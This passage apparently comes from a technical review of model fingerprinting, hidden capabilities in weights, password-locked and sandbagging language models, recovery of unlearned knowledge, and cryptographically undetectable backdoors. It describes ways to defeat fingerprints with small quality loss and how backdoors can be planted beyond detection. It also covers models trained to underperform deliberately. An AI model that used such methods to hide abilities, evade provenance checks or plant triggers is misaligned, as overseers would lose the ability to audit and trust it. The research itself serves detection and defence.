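Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this test, just as it defeats a watermark. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test, which relies on W_gate and W_up having to keep their units in the same order. The test pairs the units of the two models twice, once by their activations from W_gate and once by those from W_up, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If unit 5 of one model pairs with unit 900 of the other both times, and most other units also keep the same partner, the models are probably related.

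This version has no exact guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. All the related pairs scored close to zero. Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, the scores were 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last would count as a match at a threshold of 0.05, but in four independent tests, at least one score would fall below 0.05 by chance about 19% of the time.

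The second test also worked after heavier changes. Zhu and colleagues replaced each MLP layer in turn with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The replacement layers still scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The test could also identify which layers Meta had kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

Neither test is meant to detect distillation, in which a new model is trained from random weights on another model's outputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe weight fingerprints as typically weak after distillation or after merging several models.

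Zhang and Goldstein use the embedding matrices, which may remain comparable even if the models have different vocabularies. They find the rotation that best aligns the vectors of shared tokens, and then the reordering of coordinates closest to that rotation. For a width of d and a total agreement t between the two, their p-value is

p = d! · exp(−t²/2)

The factor d! corrects for the number of reorderings that could have matched by chance. With d = 4,096, perfect agreement gives t = 4,096, but any t above about 245 is significant. A related model can therefore lose more than 90% of the agreement and still be recognisable.

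### False positives and the cost of removal

Other fingerprints give a similarity score instead of a p-value, so users have to choose a threshold. Zhang and Goldstein compared several on LeaFBench, a test set of related and unrelated models, setting each threshold to allow 1% false positives. Their own method detected all the related pairs. HuRef, which compares products of weight matrices that stay the same under changes of basis, detected 94.3%. REEF, which compares activations, detected 63.4%.

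REEF measures similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations leaves the CKA score unchanged. But the score can be high for unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a score of 0.976 with 200 inputs and 8,192 activations per input. Random numbers would score almost the same, because their expected score is about d/(d + n) for d activations and n inputs. A corrected version of CKA removes this bias.

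CKA is also a poor guide to how much further training a model has had. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured a CKA of 0.74 between Llama 2's chat model and Vicuna, a related model fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, but 0.998 for a related Chinese model trained on 13 billion tokens. The paper's alternative method finds groups of units that are active together and compares when they are active, which does not depend on the order of the units.

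He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, fingerprint models using the singular values of W_gate. Reordering the hidden units or rotating the residual stream does not change these values, but moving the normalisation gains into W_gate does. For each layer, they measure how evenly the largest singular values are spread. They average these measurements within eight groups of neighbouring layers, then compare two models by the squared correlation between their two sets of eight averages.

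On 29 pairs of models, the method scored all 14 unrelated pairs below 0.23 and the related pairs, including compressed and pruned models, above 0.91. The method did worse on a larger set of 120 pairs. With a threshold of 0.9, it found 90% of the related pairs and wrongly linked 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%). At that rate, comparing one suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 44 false matches.

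He and colleagues also measured how much removing this fingerprint harms the model. Changing W_gate by 2% of its overall size along its strongest singular directions lowered the similarity to the original from nearly 1 to 0.65 and raised perplexity by 12.4%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the fingerprint. A more careful change lowered the similarity to 0.891, just below the threshold, and raised perplexity by only 3.1%. Someone who knows the method can therefore avoid detection with a small loss in model quality, whereas shuffling the units causes no loss.

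### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025, a group called Honest AGI accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several alternative MLPs and uses only some of them for each token. Honest AGI claimed that Huawei had converted the Qwen model to this design and trained it further, a process called upcycling.

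The evidence comes from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, in which Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) took the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, and compared how these four numbers vary from layer to layer in different models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The patterns of the two models' MLP weights were also similar. As a check, they examined a Qwen model that its developers had openly upcycled from a smaller one, and it too had kept much of the smaller model's pattern.

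Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation in a public statement that month. It said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used.

The correlation is unusual, and the method found 99.2% of related pairs with 1% false positives in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. But neither result shows how likely two independently trained models are to match this closely. Twelve models give only 66 pairs to compare, and Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attribute partly to shared training methods. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring points may be similar, so a high correlation is weaker evidence than the number of layers suggests.

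A low correlation would not have cleared Huawei either. Multiplying the value matrices by a different factor in each layer, and dividing the output matrices by the same factor, would disguise the pattern in both without changing the function the model computes.

Matching individual units or embedding coordinates would test the accusation more directly. A similar training method might produce a similar curve over a few dozen layers but would be very unlikely to put thousands of units in the same order.

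## Can a whole capability lie dormant in the weights?

A watermark needs only a few dozen bytes, but a useful ability may take up a large part of a network's weights. The July 2026 version of Sonoda and colleagues' theorem shows exactly how idealised networks can store whole functions without affecting the output, and how those functions can then be brought out.

### Storing functions in a null space

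Their network has one hidden layer, with a unit for every possible combination of input weights a and threshold b. A function γ(a, b) gives the output weight of each unit, and the network computes

S[γ](x) = ∫ γ(a, b)·σ(a·x − b) da db

where σ is the activation function. Each unit is nonlinear, but S is linear in γ, so adding two sets of output weights adds the functions they produce. The null space of S contains every γ that produces zero on all possible inputs, not just on a dataset.

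Six relu units with a single input x give a small example:

relu(x − 1) − relu(1 − x) + relu(x + 1) − relu(−x − 1) − 2·relu(x) + 2·relu(−x)

Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, the sum is (x − 1) + (x + 1) − 2x = 0 for every x. All six units have nonzero output weights, but adding them to a network doesn't change its output.

The storage theorem is easiest to follow in different coordinates. For each input x, the weights γ determine an infinite list of numbers, and the activation function fixes which single combination of them becomes the output. Suppose this combination is just the first number, and the list is

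(f0(x), f1(x), f2(x), …)

The network then outputs f0, while f1, f2 and the rest have no effect. There are two ways to bring out f1:

- Replace the activation function with one that picks out the second number. The choice of replacement depends only on the position of f1 in the list.
- Keep the activation function and add (f1(x) − f0(x), 0, 0, …) to the list, which becomes (f1(x), f1(x), f2(x), …). The network now outputs f1, and the stored copy is still there.

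The theorem requires the squared sizes of the stored functions to have a finite sum, so any sequence that doesn't meet this condition must first be scaled down. Sonoda and colleagues' example scaling shrinks the twentieth function to less than a millionth of its original size. Restoring it to full size when reading it out therefore magnifies any error in the weights more than a million times.

### What the weight change already contains

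The second method computes its weight change from f1 − f0, so the change contains everything needed to turn f0 into f1. Adding the same change to a network that outputs f0 but stores nothing in the null space would also produce f1. This is because S is linear, so S[γ + δ] = S[γ] + S[δ], and the part of γ in the null space contributes nothing to either side.

According to the theorem, the smallest change that produces f1 has size ‖f1 − f0‖/√c, where c is a constant that depends on the activation function and how size is measured. This size does not depend on what the null space contains, so storing f1 in advance does not make it smaller.

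The weight change therefore copies the stored function to the output and does not work like a short key. The function is still in the weights, since someone who knows only its position can recover it with the first method and then compute the change. The theorem proves that a function can be stored this way, but not that a small or accidental change could release it.

In an ordinary network, a small change can reveal much more, because the output is not linear in all the weights together. In the earlier toy unit with output weight 0, changing that one weight is enough, because the input weights supply the rest of the function. To decide whether a capability was already in the weights, we therefore need to know how much information the step that revealed it added.

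### Networks of finite width

A finite network can approximate these null distributions. Sonoda and colleagues choose N units at random from one of them and keep the total size of the output weights at 1, so that small weights can't explain a small output. The network's root-mean-square output is then typically √(E/N), where E is the average squared output of a single unit. Reducing it by a factor of 10 therefore takes 100 times as many units. If E is 1, a network of 10,000 units has a root-mean-square output of about 0.01.

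This result covers storing the function, but not the weight change needed to retrieve it. That change has to match the stored function, and Sonoda and colleagues leave open whether any learning algorithm would produce it.

### Two networks in one set of weights

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) showed in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* that a practical network's weights can hold a second network. They trained the image network ResNet50 to do one task with its weights in the usual order and another after a secret reordering, which is determined by a key of a few hundred bits or less. Unlike the symmetry that moves whole units with their connections and preserves the network's function, this reordering moves individual weights and changes the function completely.

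The table gives test accuracy on objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Task | Trained alone | Lowest result when sharing with one other task | All four tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 94.00% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 75.15% | 74.89% |
| SVHN | 97.94% | 97.74% | 97.73% |
| GTSRB | 97.61% | 97.25% | 97.52% |

With ten keys for the same task, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. These versions store separate normalisation statistics for each key, which an inspector could notice. Accuracy fell more with a type of normalisation that needs no stored statistics. The four-task network then scored 90.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.4% for a network trained on that task alone.

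Both networks use the same weight values, so the second is not stored in inert directions. It can probably fit because many weight settings do the first task about equally well. Joint training finds one that also does the second task when the weights are reordered.

The key in the main experiment is only a few hundred bits long, too short to supply the second network, so the ability must have come from the weights. That conclusion would not follow if the order of the weights could be chosen freely. Guo and colleagues also took an ordinary CIFAR-100 network with nothing hidden in it and reordered its weights to match a separately trained CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The reordered network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10. One ResNet50 layer has 36,864 weights, and specifying an arbitrary order for them takes about 506,000 bits, or 13.7 bits per weight, which is enough for the order to supply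 the second network by itself.

Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether any reordering of a network's weights achieves a given loss is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even a complete search could falsely flag an ordinary network, since its weights can also be reordered to do a second task fairly well.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. This lock is a kind of backdoor, but fine-tuning can remove it without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.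 Fine-tuning on one type of problem also restored performance on other types, even some locked with different passwords.

One solved problem contains little information about how to solve the rest, so most of the restored ability must already have been in the weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested this on larger models in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, and the other had to find out which were deliberately underperforming. Two were, both based on Llama 3.3 70B. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and the other, Oak, only on a set of computer-security puzzles. Training on one correct demonstration of the relevant task raised both models above the level they reached with the password.

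Oak's improvement was too large for the lock to explain. The password raised its puzzle score by 13 points, but a single demonstration raised it by about 35. The other roughly 22 points must have come from something else, such as an ability the model had not fully used even with the password.

Models with no lock also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the demonstrated winning moves. Improvement after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a lock. Even when the investigators could train the models, they classified only two of the five correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train Oak on the puzzles.

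Unlocking a capability can also require training on the right task. Training Cedar on a science question improved its score on the security puzzles by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its score on the puzzles. Random changes to the weights were unreliable. Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best accuracy under random noise by its normal accuracy. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the model was underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where it was not.

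### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning raises the same difficulty, because fine-tuning on the forgotten material may teach it again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly, as zero mutual information between the weights and the forgotten fact. For example, if a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same as if the true year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training.

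Their test has three steps:

1. Unlearn a set of facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of them.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The fine-tuning can restore access to the held-out facts, but it cannot teach them. For each of three unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B, it brought accuracy on these facts back to at least 88% of the original model's. A model that had lost all the facts would still score above zero on this measure, because it could guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. Even so, most of the knowledge evidently remained in the weights.

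Deeb and Roger recovered less of the unlearned information when the facts were invented birthdays they had taught the model shortly before unlearning. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

Later studies found similar recovery. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few forgotten or related examples fully restored the lost knowledge. Biology examples restored knowledge of cybersecurity and vice versa, although learning one does not teach the other. Irrelevant examples restored nothing. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), however, restored forgotten content with harmless text that contained none of it, and attributes the recovery to the text's syntactic similarity to that content. A model retrained without the content should not recover it this way, so it is a useful control.

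Some unlearning is harder to undo by retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five unlearned topics and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. These results are consistent with the knowledge having been removed, but another kind of fine-tuning might still recover more of it.

The speed of recovery is harder to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tunes every model on 50 forgotten documents for at most 500 steps. A fixed budget allows a fair comparison between methods, but it does not measure how much knowledge remains.

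*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a baseline by removing a topic from the pretraining data, so that the models never saw it. These models resisted learning the topic through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training.

Slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, because suppression can make a model slower to learn a topic than if it had never seen it. *DETER* (2026) found that actively suppressing a topic during pretraining, in addition to filtering it out, more than doubled the difficulty of teaching it later.

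### Checking the weights directly

Researchers can see whether the knowledge is still there when a network is very small. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "x1, x5 and x8 are all true". The weights into each hidden unit show which clauses it detects.

They erased one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method subtracts the weight change that extra training on the clause would cause. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything else. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 passes through data without that clause.

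| Method | Change in the clause's weights (0 = none, 1 = unrelated) | Networks that recovered the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0% |

The first two methods had left the weights pointing in almost the same direction as before. During recovery from the task-vector method, 96% to 100% of the weights' movement was along the line of the original erasure. For a clause with four variables, movement in a random direction would average about 42%. Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on other clauses reverses the erasure rather than just disturbing it at random, probably because the clauses share features.

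### Testing activations without supplying the answer

In larger models, researchers often move activations from one model to another. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) tested a model unlearned with RMU, a method that disrupts activations on a chosen topic. Replacing the model's activations at one layer with those of the original model raised its accuracy on biology questions from 31% to 63%, close to the original's 65%.

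A control experiment showed that the answers came from the transferred activations. Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the answer options in a different order, then transferred its activations to the unlearned model. The unlearned model gave the letter that was correct in the original model's version 61% of the time, and the letter that was correct in its own version only 13% of the time.

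*TULIP* (2026) supports this interpretation. It found that a model that had never learned a fact could express it from transferred activations as well as a model that had learned it. Forming a fact and expressing it are separate steps, so a model's ability to express a supplied fact is no evidence that the fact is stored in its weights.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, transfer activations in the other direction, from the unlearned model into the original, and measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the right answer. Their score is this drop divided by the drop caused by activations from a model that was never trained on the material. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in that model. At one layer in their example, the drops were 0.299 and 1.299, which gives a score of 0.23.

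One model trained to answer "I don't know" averaged only 0.076, scoring 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and other details. Training had changed what the model said about most facts, but those facts could still be recovered from inside it. Across 150 unlearned models and eight methods, the best versions of some other methods scored above 0.7.

### Inert or suppressed?

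Recovered knowledge may have been inert, or another part of the network may have been suppressing it. Two versions of the toy network show the difference. In one, the unit relu(7·x1 − 4·x2) has output weight 0. The other has two copies of the unit, with output weights 1 and −1, so they cancel. The units don't affect the output in either version. Changing the 7 to an 8 in the first version doesn't change the output for any input. Making the same change to one copy in the second version raises or lowers the output on (1, 1) by 1, depending on the copy.

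One test is to disturb the weights thought to hold the capability and see whether ordinary outputs change. Another is to remove the suspected suppressor and see whether the capability returns. The second test must use only information from the model itself, because otherwise the capability could come from the added information rather than the weights.

Sharma and Trivedi ran a test of the second kind. They calculated the difference between an unlearned model's average activations on the forgotten topic and on general questions, then removed this direction at one layer. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49% for the model unlearned with RMU, and from 24% to 39% for the one unlearned with ELM. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. A single direction cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so part of the knowledge was still in the weights and something was suppressing it.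 The rest may be gone, or recovering it may take a more complicated change.

A password lock also suggests that the capability is suppressed, since the same weights must produce good answers when the password is present and so cannot be inert on all inputs.

A suppressor can also make other weights inert. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a small ReLU network in which training had pushed a feature below a unit's activation threshold, so small changes to the unit's input weights had no effect. Restoring one bias to its earlier value partly exposed the feature again. The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

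None of these experiments shows that a language model's hidden ability was in completely disconnected weights. Lee and colleagues' method could miss such an ability, because a unit with output weight 0 adds nothing to the residual stream they transfer. Fine-tuning is more likely to find it, because the gradient for the output weight is proportional to the unit's activation. If the unit computes something useful for the training examples, training will start to connect it.

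## Can a backdoor be invisible to someone who holds all the weights?

Behavioural tests are unlikely to find a backdoor unless they include its trigger, but someone who has the weights could inspect them for signs of it. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, no practical inspection can reliably detect a backdoor. None of these proofs applies to an ordinary trained language model.

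### Two kinds of undetectability

Undetectability is a property of a training process. Suppose an honest trainer and a dishonest one both use random numbers during training, so each could produce many different sets of weights. A detector receives all the weights of one model and has to decide which trainer made it.

**Statistical undetectability** means that the two trainers produce almost the same distribution of weights. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest gap any test can achieve between its chance of flagging a dishonest model and its chance of flagging an honest one. If the distance is 0.1 and the two trainers are equally likely, the best possible detector is right 55% of the time, however much computing power it has.

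**Computational undetectability** is a weaker property. The two distributions may differ a great deal, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Like the security of encryption, this guarantee depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. It fails if someone finds a fast algorithm for them, and it may not hold for small networks.

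*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives separate, precise definitions of undetectable backdoors for black-box and white-box detectors. Its black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, any procedure for training a classifier has a dishonest counterpart whose backdoor no efficient tester can find from inputs and outputs.

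The trigger in this theorem is a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even someone who reads all the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. They can, however, see the part of the network that checks signatures, so they can tell that the model has a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but its gradient is zero for every loss. The rewrite adds one layer and increases the network's size by at most a constant factor. Every direction in weight space is then inert to first order, and gradient descent cannot change the network. This would protect a backdoor from further training, but an inspector could easily notice that all the gradients were zero.

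### Networks with random hidden weights

The white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. Training sets the output weights in the Fourier network, but in the ReLU network it sets only the threshold that turns the hidden activations into a yes-or-no answer.

| Network | Each hidden unit computes | Problem assumed to be hard |
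|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | The cosine of a random weighted sum | Finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice |
| Random ReLU network | The relu of a random weighted sum | Sparse PCA |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and many newer encryption methods rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in one. Sparse PCA here means deciding whether random data vary slightly more along some unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

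In the backdoored Fourier network, the hidden weights look like normally distributed random numbers, but their projections onto one secret direction cluster around evenly spaced values. Adding the secret vector to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(z + π) = −cos(z), every hidden activation changes sign. For example, activations of 0.6 and −0.2 with output weights 2 and 1 give a score of 1. The shift changes the score to −1, so the network gives the opposite answer.

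The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only how the random numbers are drawn, so a proof that the trainer ran that algorithm would not rule out a backdoor unless the client also supplied or checked the random numbers.

These backdoors have weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after it is changed to trigger the backdoor can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector and use it on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors would survive if gradient descent later changed the hidden weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the secret in the Fourier network gives its owner no real advantage, because an attacker without it can efficiently find input changes that work even better.

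Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the Fourier version with standard Python libraries. Their main network had 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, and the secret vector involved 10 of the inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean network. Adding the secret vector changed 86.9% of predictions, while adding a random fake vector changed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. After they tightened one parameter, the secret vector changed 99.8% to 99.9% of predictions, and the fake vector still changed about half.

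Three tests on the weights and three on the outputs found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean networks, or between two clean networks. The comparison between clean networks is evidence that the tests don't raise false alarms. Collins and colleagues take it as evidence that the tests are sensitive enough, but a test that never detected anything would give the same result. Running the tests on a backdoor known to be detectable would be a better check of their sensitivity.

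The largest networks had 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues did not examine whether the lattice problem is hard at that size or try a detector designed for this backdoor. Their results confirm that the backdoor works, but the claim that it is undetectable still depends on the proof. They also note that someone who logs inputs might notice the same vector recurring, a possibility the proof does not cover.

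### A secret vector that the first layer almost erases

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in a class of deep networks. Their idea is closely related to null spaces, with the roles of weights and inputs reversed. In the earlier sections, a weight change ΔW had no effect on an activation vector a if ΔW·a = 0. Here the first layer's matrix A stays fixed and the input changes by a vector z, which has no effect if A·z = 0.

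For example, the earlier matrix W, with rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), maps (6, −3, 1) to zero. Adding this vector to the input (1, 0, 1) gives (7, −3, 2), and W produces (1, 3) for both inputs.

Every matrix with fewer outputs than inputs maps some nonzero vectors exactly to zero. Linear algebra finds these vectors quickly, so one could not stay secret. Finding one becomes hard if its entries must be whole numbers from a limited range. A matrix of random real numbers almost never maps a nonzero vector of this restricted kind exactly to zero, but it maps a few of them very close to zero.

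A counting argument shows how close. For n inputs, there are 2^n vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, and a typical one produces outputs of size about √n. The chance that all m outputs are smaller than κ·√n is roughly κ^m, so about 2^n·κ^m vectors meet this limit. That number falls to one when

κ ≈ 2^(−n/m)

With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the best of about 10³⁰ vectors produces outputs around a thousandth of the typical size.

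Honest networks contain such vectors too, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The best known efficient method reaches a κ of about √(m/n), which is 0.32 in this example instead of 0.001. A trainer who controls the random first layer can know one of the vectors from the start. The backdoor therefore consists almost entirely of the trainer's knowledge about the weights. Even unlimited computing power barely helps a detector, because an exhaustive search would find such vectors in honest networks too.

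### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of independent normal random numbers with fewer outputs than inputs, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they cannot stretch or shrink the distance between two vectors by more than fixed factors. The ratio between the largest and smallest factors is the distortion β.
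- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

For any efficient training algorithm that produces such networks, there is a dishonest version with two properties. The total variation distance between honest and altered models, including all their weights, is at most of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The secret also gives its owner an advantage of at least the order of

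2^(n/m) / (β·√(n·m))

The advantage is the ratio of two distances between outputs. The numerator is the smallest distance that an efficient attacker without the secret can achieve between the outputs for two different inputs. The denominator is the largest distance between the outputs for an input x and its partner x + z. The trainer benefits only if the ratio exceeds one. This part of the theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard.

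The table evaluates both formulas with β = 1, leaving out the unknown constants and logarithmic factors.

| Inputs n | First-layer outputs m | Distance, √(m/n) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 10²⁷ |

The advantage grows exponentially with n/m, so the theorem is strong only for a first layer that compresses its input heavily.

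Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that the distance cannot be much smaller, because a simple test achieves an advantage of order √(m/n). The test sums the squares of the first layer's weights. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this sum averages 1,000,000 in unaltered models and about 999,900 in altered ones. Its standard deviation across models is about 1,400, so a detector using it would be right about 51% of the time. Someone with many models from the same trainer could do better by averaging their sums, but would need about 1,800 models for the difference to reach three standard errors.

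The proof allows weights with as many digits as necessary, but in practice weights are stored with limited precision. In the last row of the table, the secret vector should produce first-layer outputs of around 10⁻²⁸. Rounding the weights to 32 bits would typically change each output by about 0.0000025, and rounding to bf16 would change it by about 0.17. The secret vector's outputs would still be far below the typical 100, but most of the theoretical advantage would be gone.

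### What the secret lets its owner do

The secret lets its owner change an input substantially while the model's output stays nearly the same. For instance, in a system that compares images by the model's outputs, an altered image could still match the original. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs could cause false matches or missed ones in sensitive systems. Unlike the signature and Fourier backdoors, the theorem does not give the owner a way to choose the output or to get a very different answer from a small change to the input.

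They demonstrated the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers in its first layer, and a simple classifier using its final output was about 89% accurate. The outputs for an image and its altered version could be orders of magnitude closer together than those for other pairs of images in the same class. But judging by the first row of the table, the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a network of this size, and they did not calculate how detectable the change was.

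In another experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues compared a secret vector with the best vectors that three search algorithms could find, using 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The best algorithm's vectors produced outputs 190 million to 390 million times larger than the secret vector's. But an honestly generated matrix of this size would almost never have a vector as good as the secret one, so the statistical guarantee does not hold. They think an efficient detector might still fail, but they have not proved it.

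The same theorem lets a trainer prove ownership of a model. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can run the model on the zero vector and on z to check that the outputs are almost equal. No efficient forger could produce another vector that passes, even with all the weights. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units would defeat many of the watermarks described earlier, but not this check, because it uses only inputs and outputs. Since revealing z gives it to everyone, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer prove they know z without disclosing it.

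### Triggers that a model learns from labelled data

To plant the backdoors above, an attacker must control a network's random numbers or its design. Many attackers control only some of the training data and try to make the model learn a trigger from examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a secret trigger rule enters training only through the labels of such examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too.

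Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker may choose the input distribution, but must use the same one for the training examples and for later tests of the backdoor. Apart from the labels, nothing in the training procedure may depend on V.

Suppose that efficient training on m labelled examples produces a model that fails to respond to a share ε1 of triggers and responds wrongly to a share ε0 of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma is that this training is itself an efficient way to learn V. To classify an input, one runs the trained model and checks whether the backdoor fires. The error rate is at most

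ε1 · P(trigger) + ε0 · P(not a trigger)

If the model misses 8% of triggers, responds to 2% of other inputs, and one input in ten is a trigger, its error rate is 0.8% + 1.8% = 2.6%. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and expect to do as well as the attacker. If a rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't install it by training either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it affects the weights only through the labels.

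The theorem assumes that the defender has correctly labelled triggers and non-triggers from the attacker's distribution. This is a strong assumption, since these examples are equivalent to the attacker's own poisoned dataset. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access alone does not provide them, and suggests that they might come from adversarial testing or investigating an incident. The result therefore does not help someone who has all the weights but no known triggers find out whether a backdoor exists.

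Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The first rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The second depended on the remainder when a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by 1,024. The attacker and defender each fine-tuned the same base model on equally large labelled datasets, with 10,000 triggers each. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs, where guessing scores 0.50.

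| Model | One position, attacker | One position, defender | All positions, attacker | All positions, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Ordinary fine-tuning could not learn the rule here, but another algorithm might, because sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security.

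Kaneko also tested triggers that required up to ten particular phrases to appear together. Example counts were measured in roughly threefold steps, and the defender needed either the same count as the attacker or one step more. In a harder version, the defender had no labelled triggers and used Piccolo, an existing search method, to propose some. This worked about as well for one or two phrases, but with ten phrases most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search also used the backdoor's exact response as its target, which a real defender might not know.

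Three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice, gave similar results. The attacker's average accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

### When defence is as hard as learning

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider an attacker who can choose the altered function directly. Their defender has an easier task than searching a model for a backdoor, because it only has to judge whether one particular input is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

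1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which differs from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

Defence would be impossible without the random trigger, because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could pass either one off as the original.

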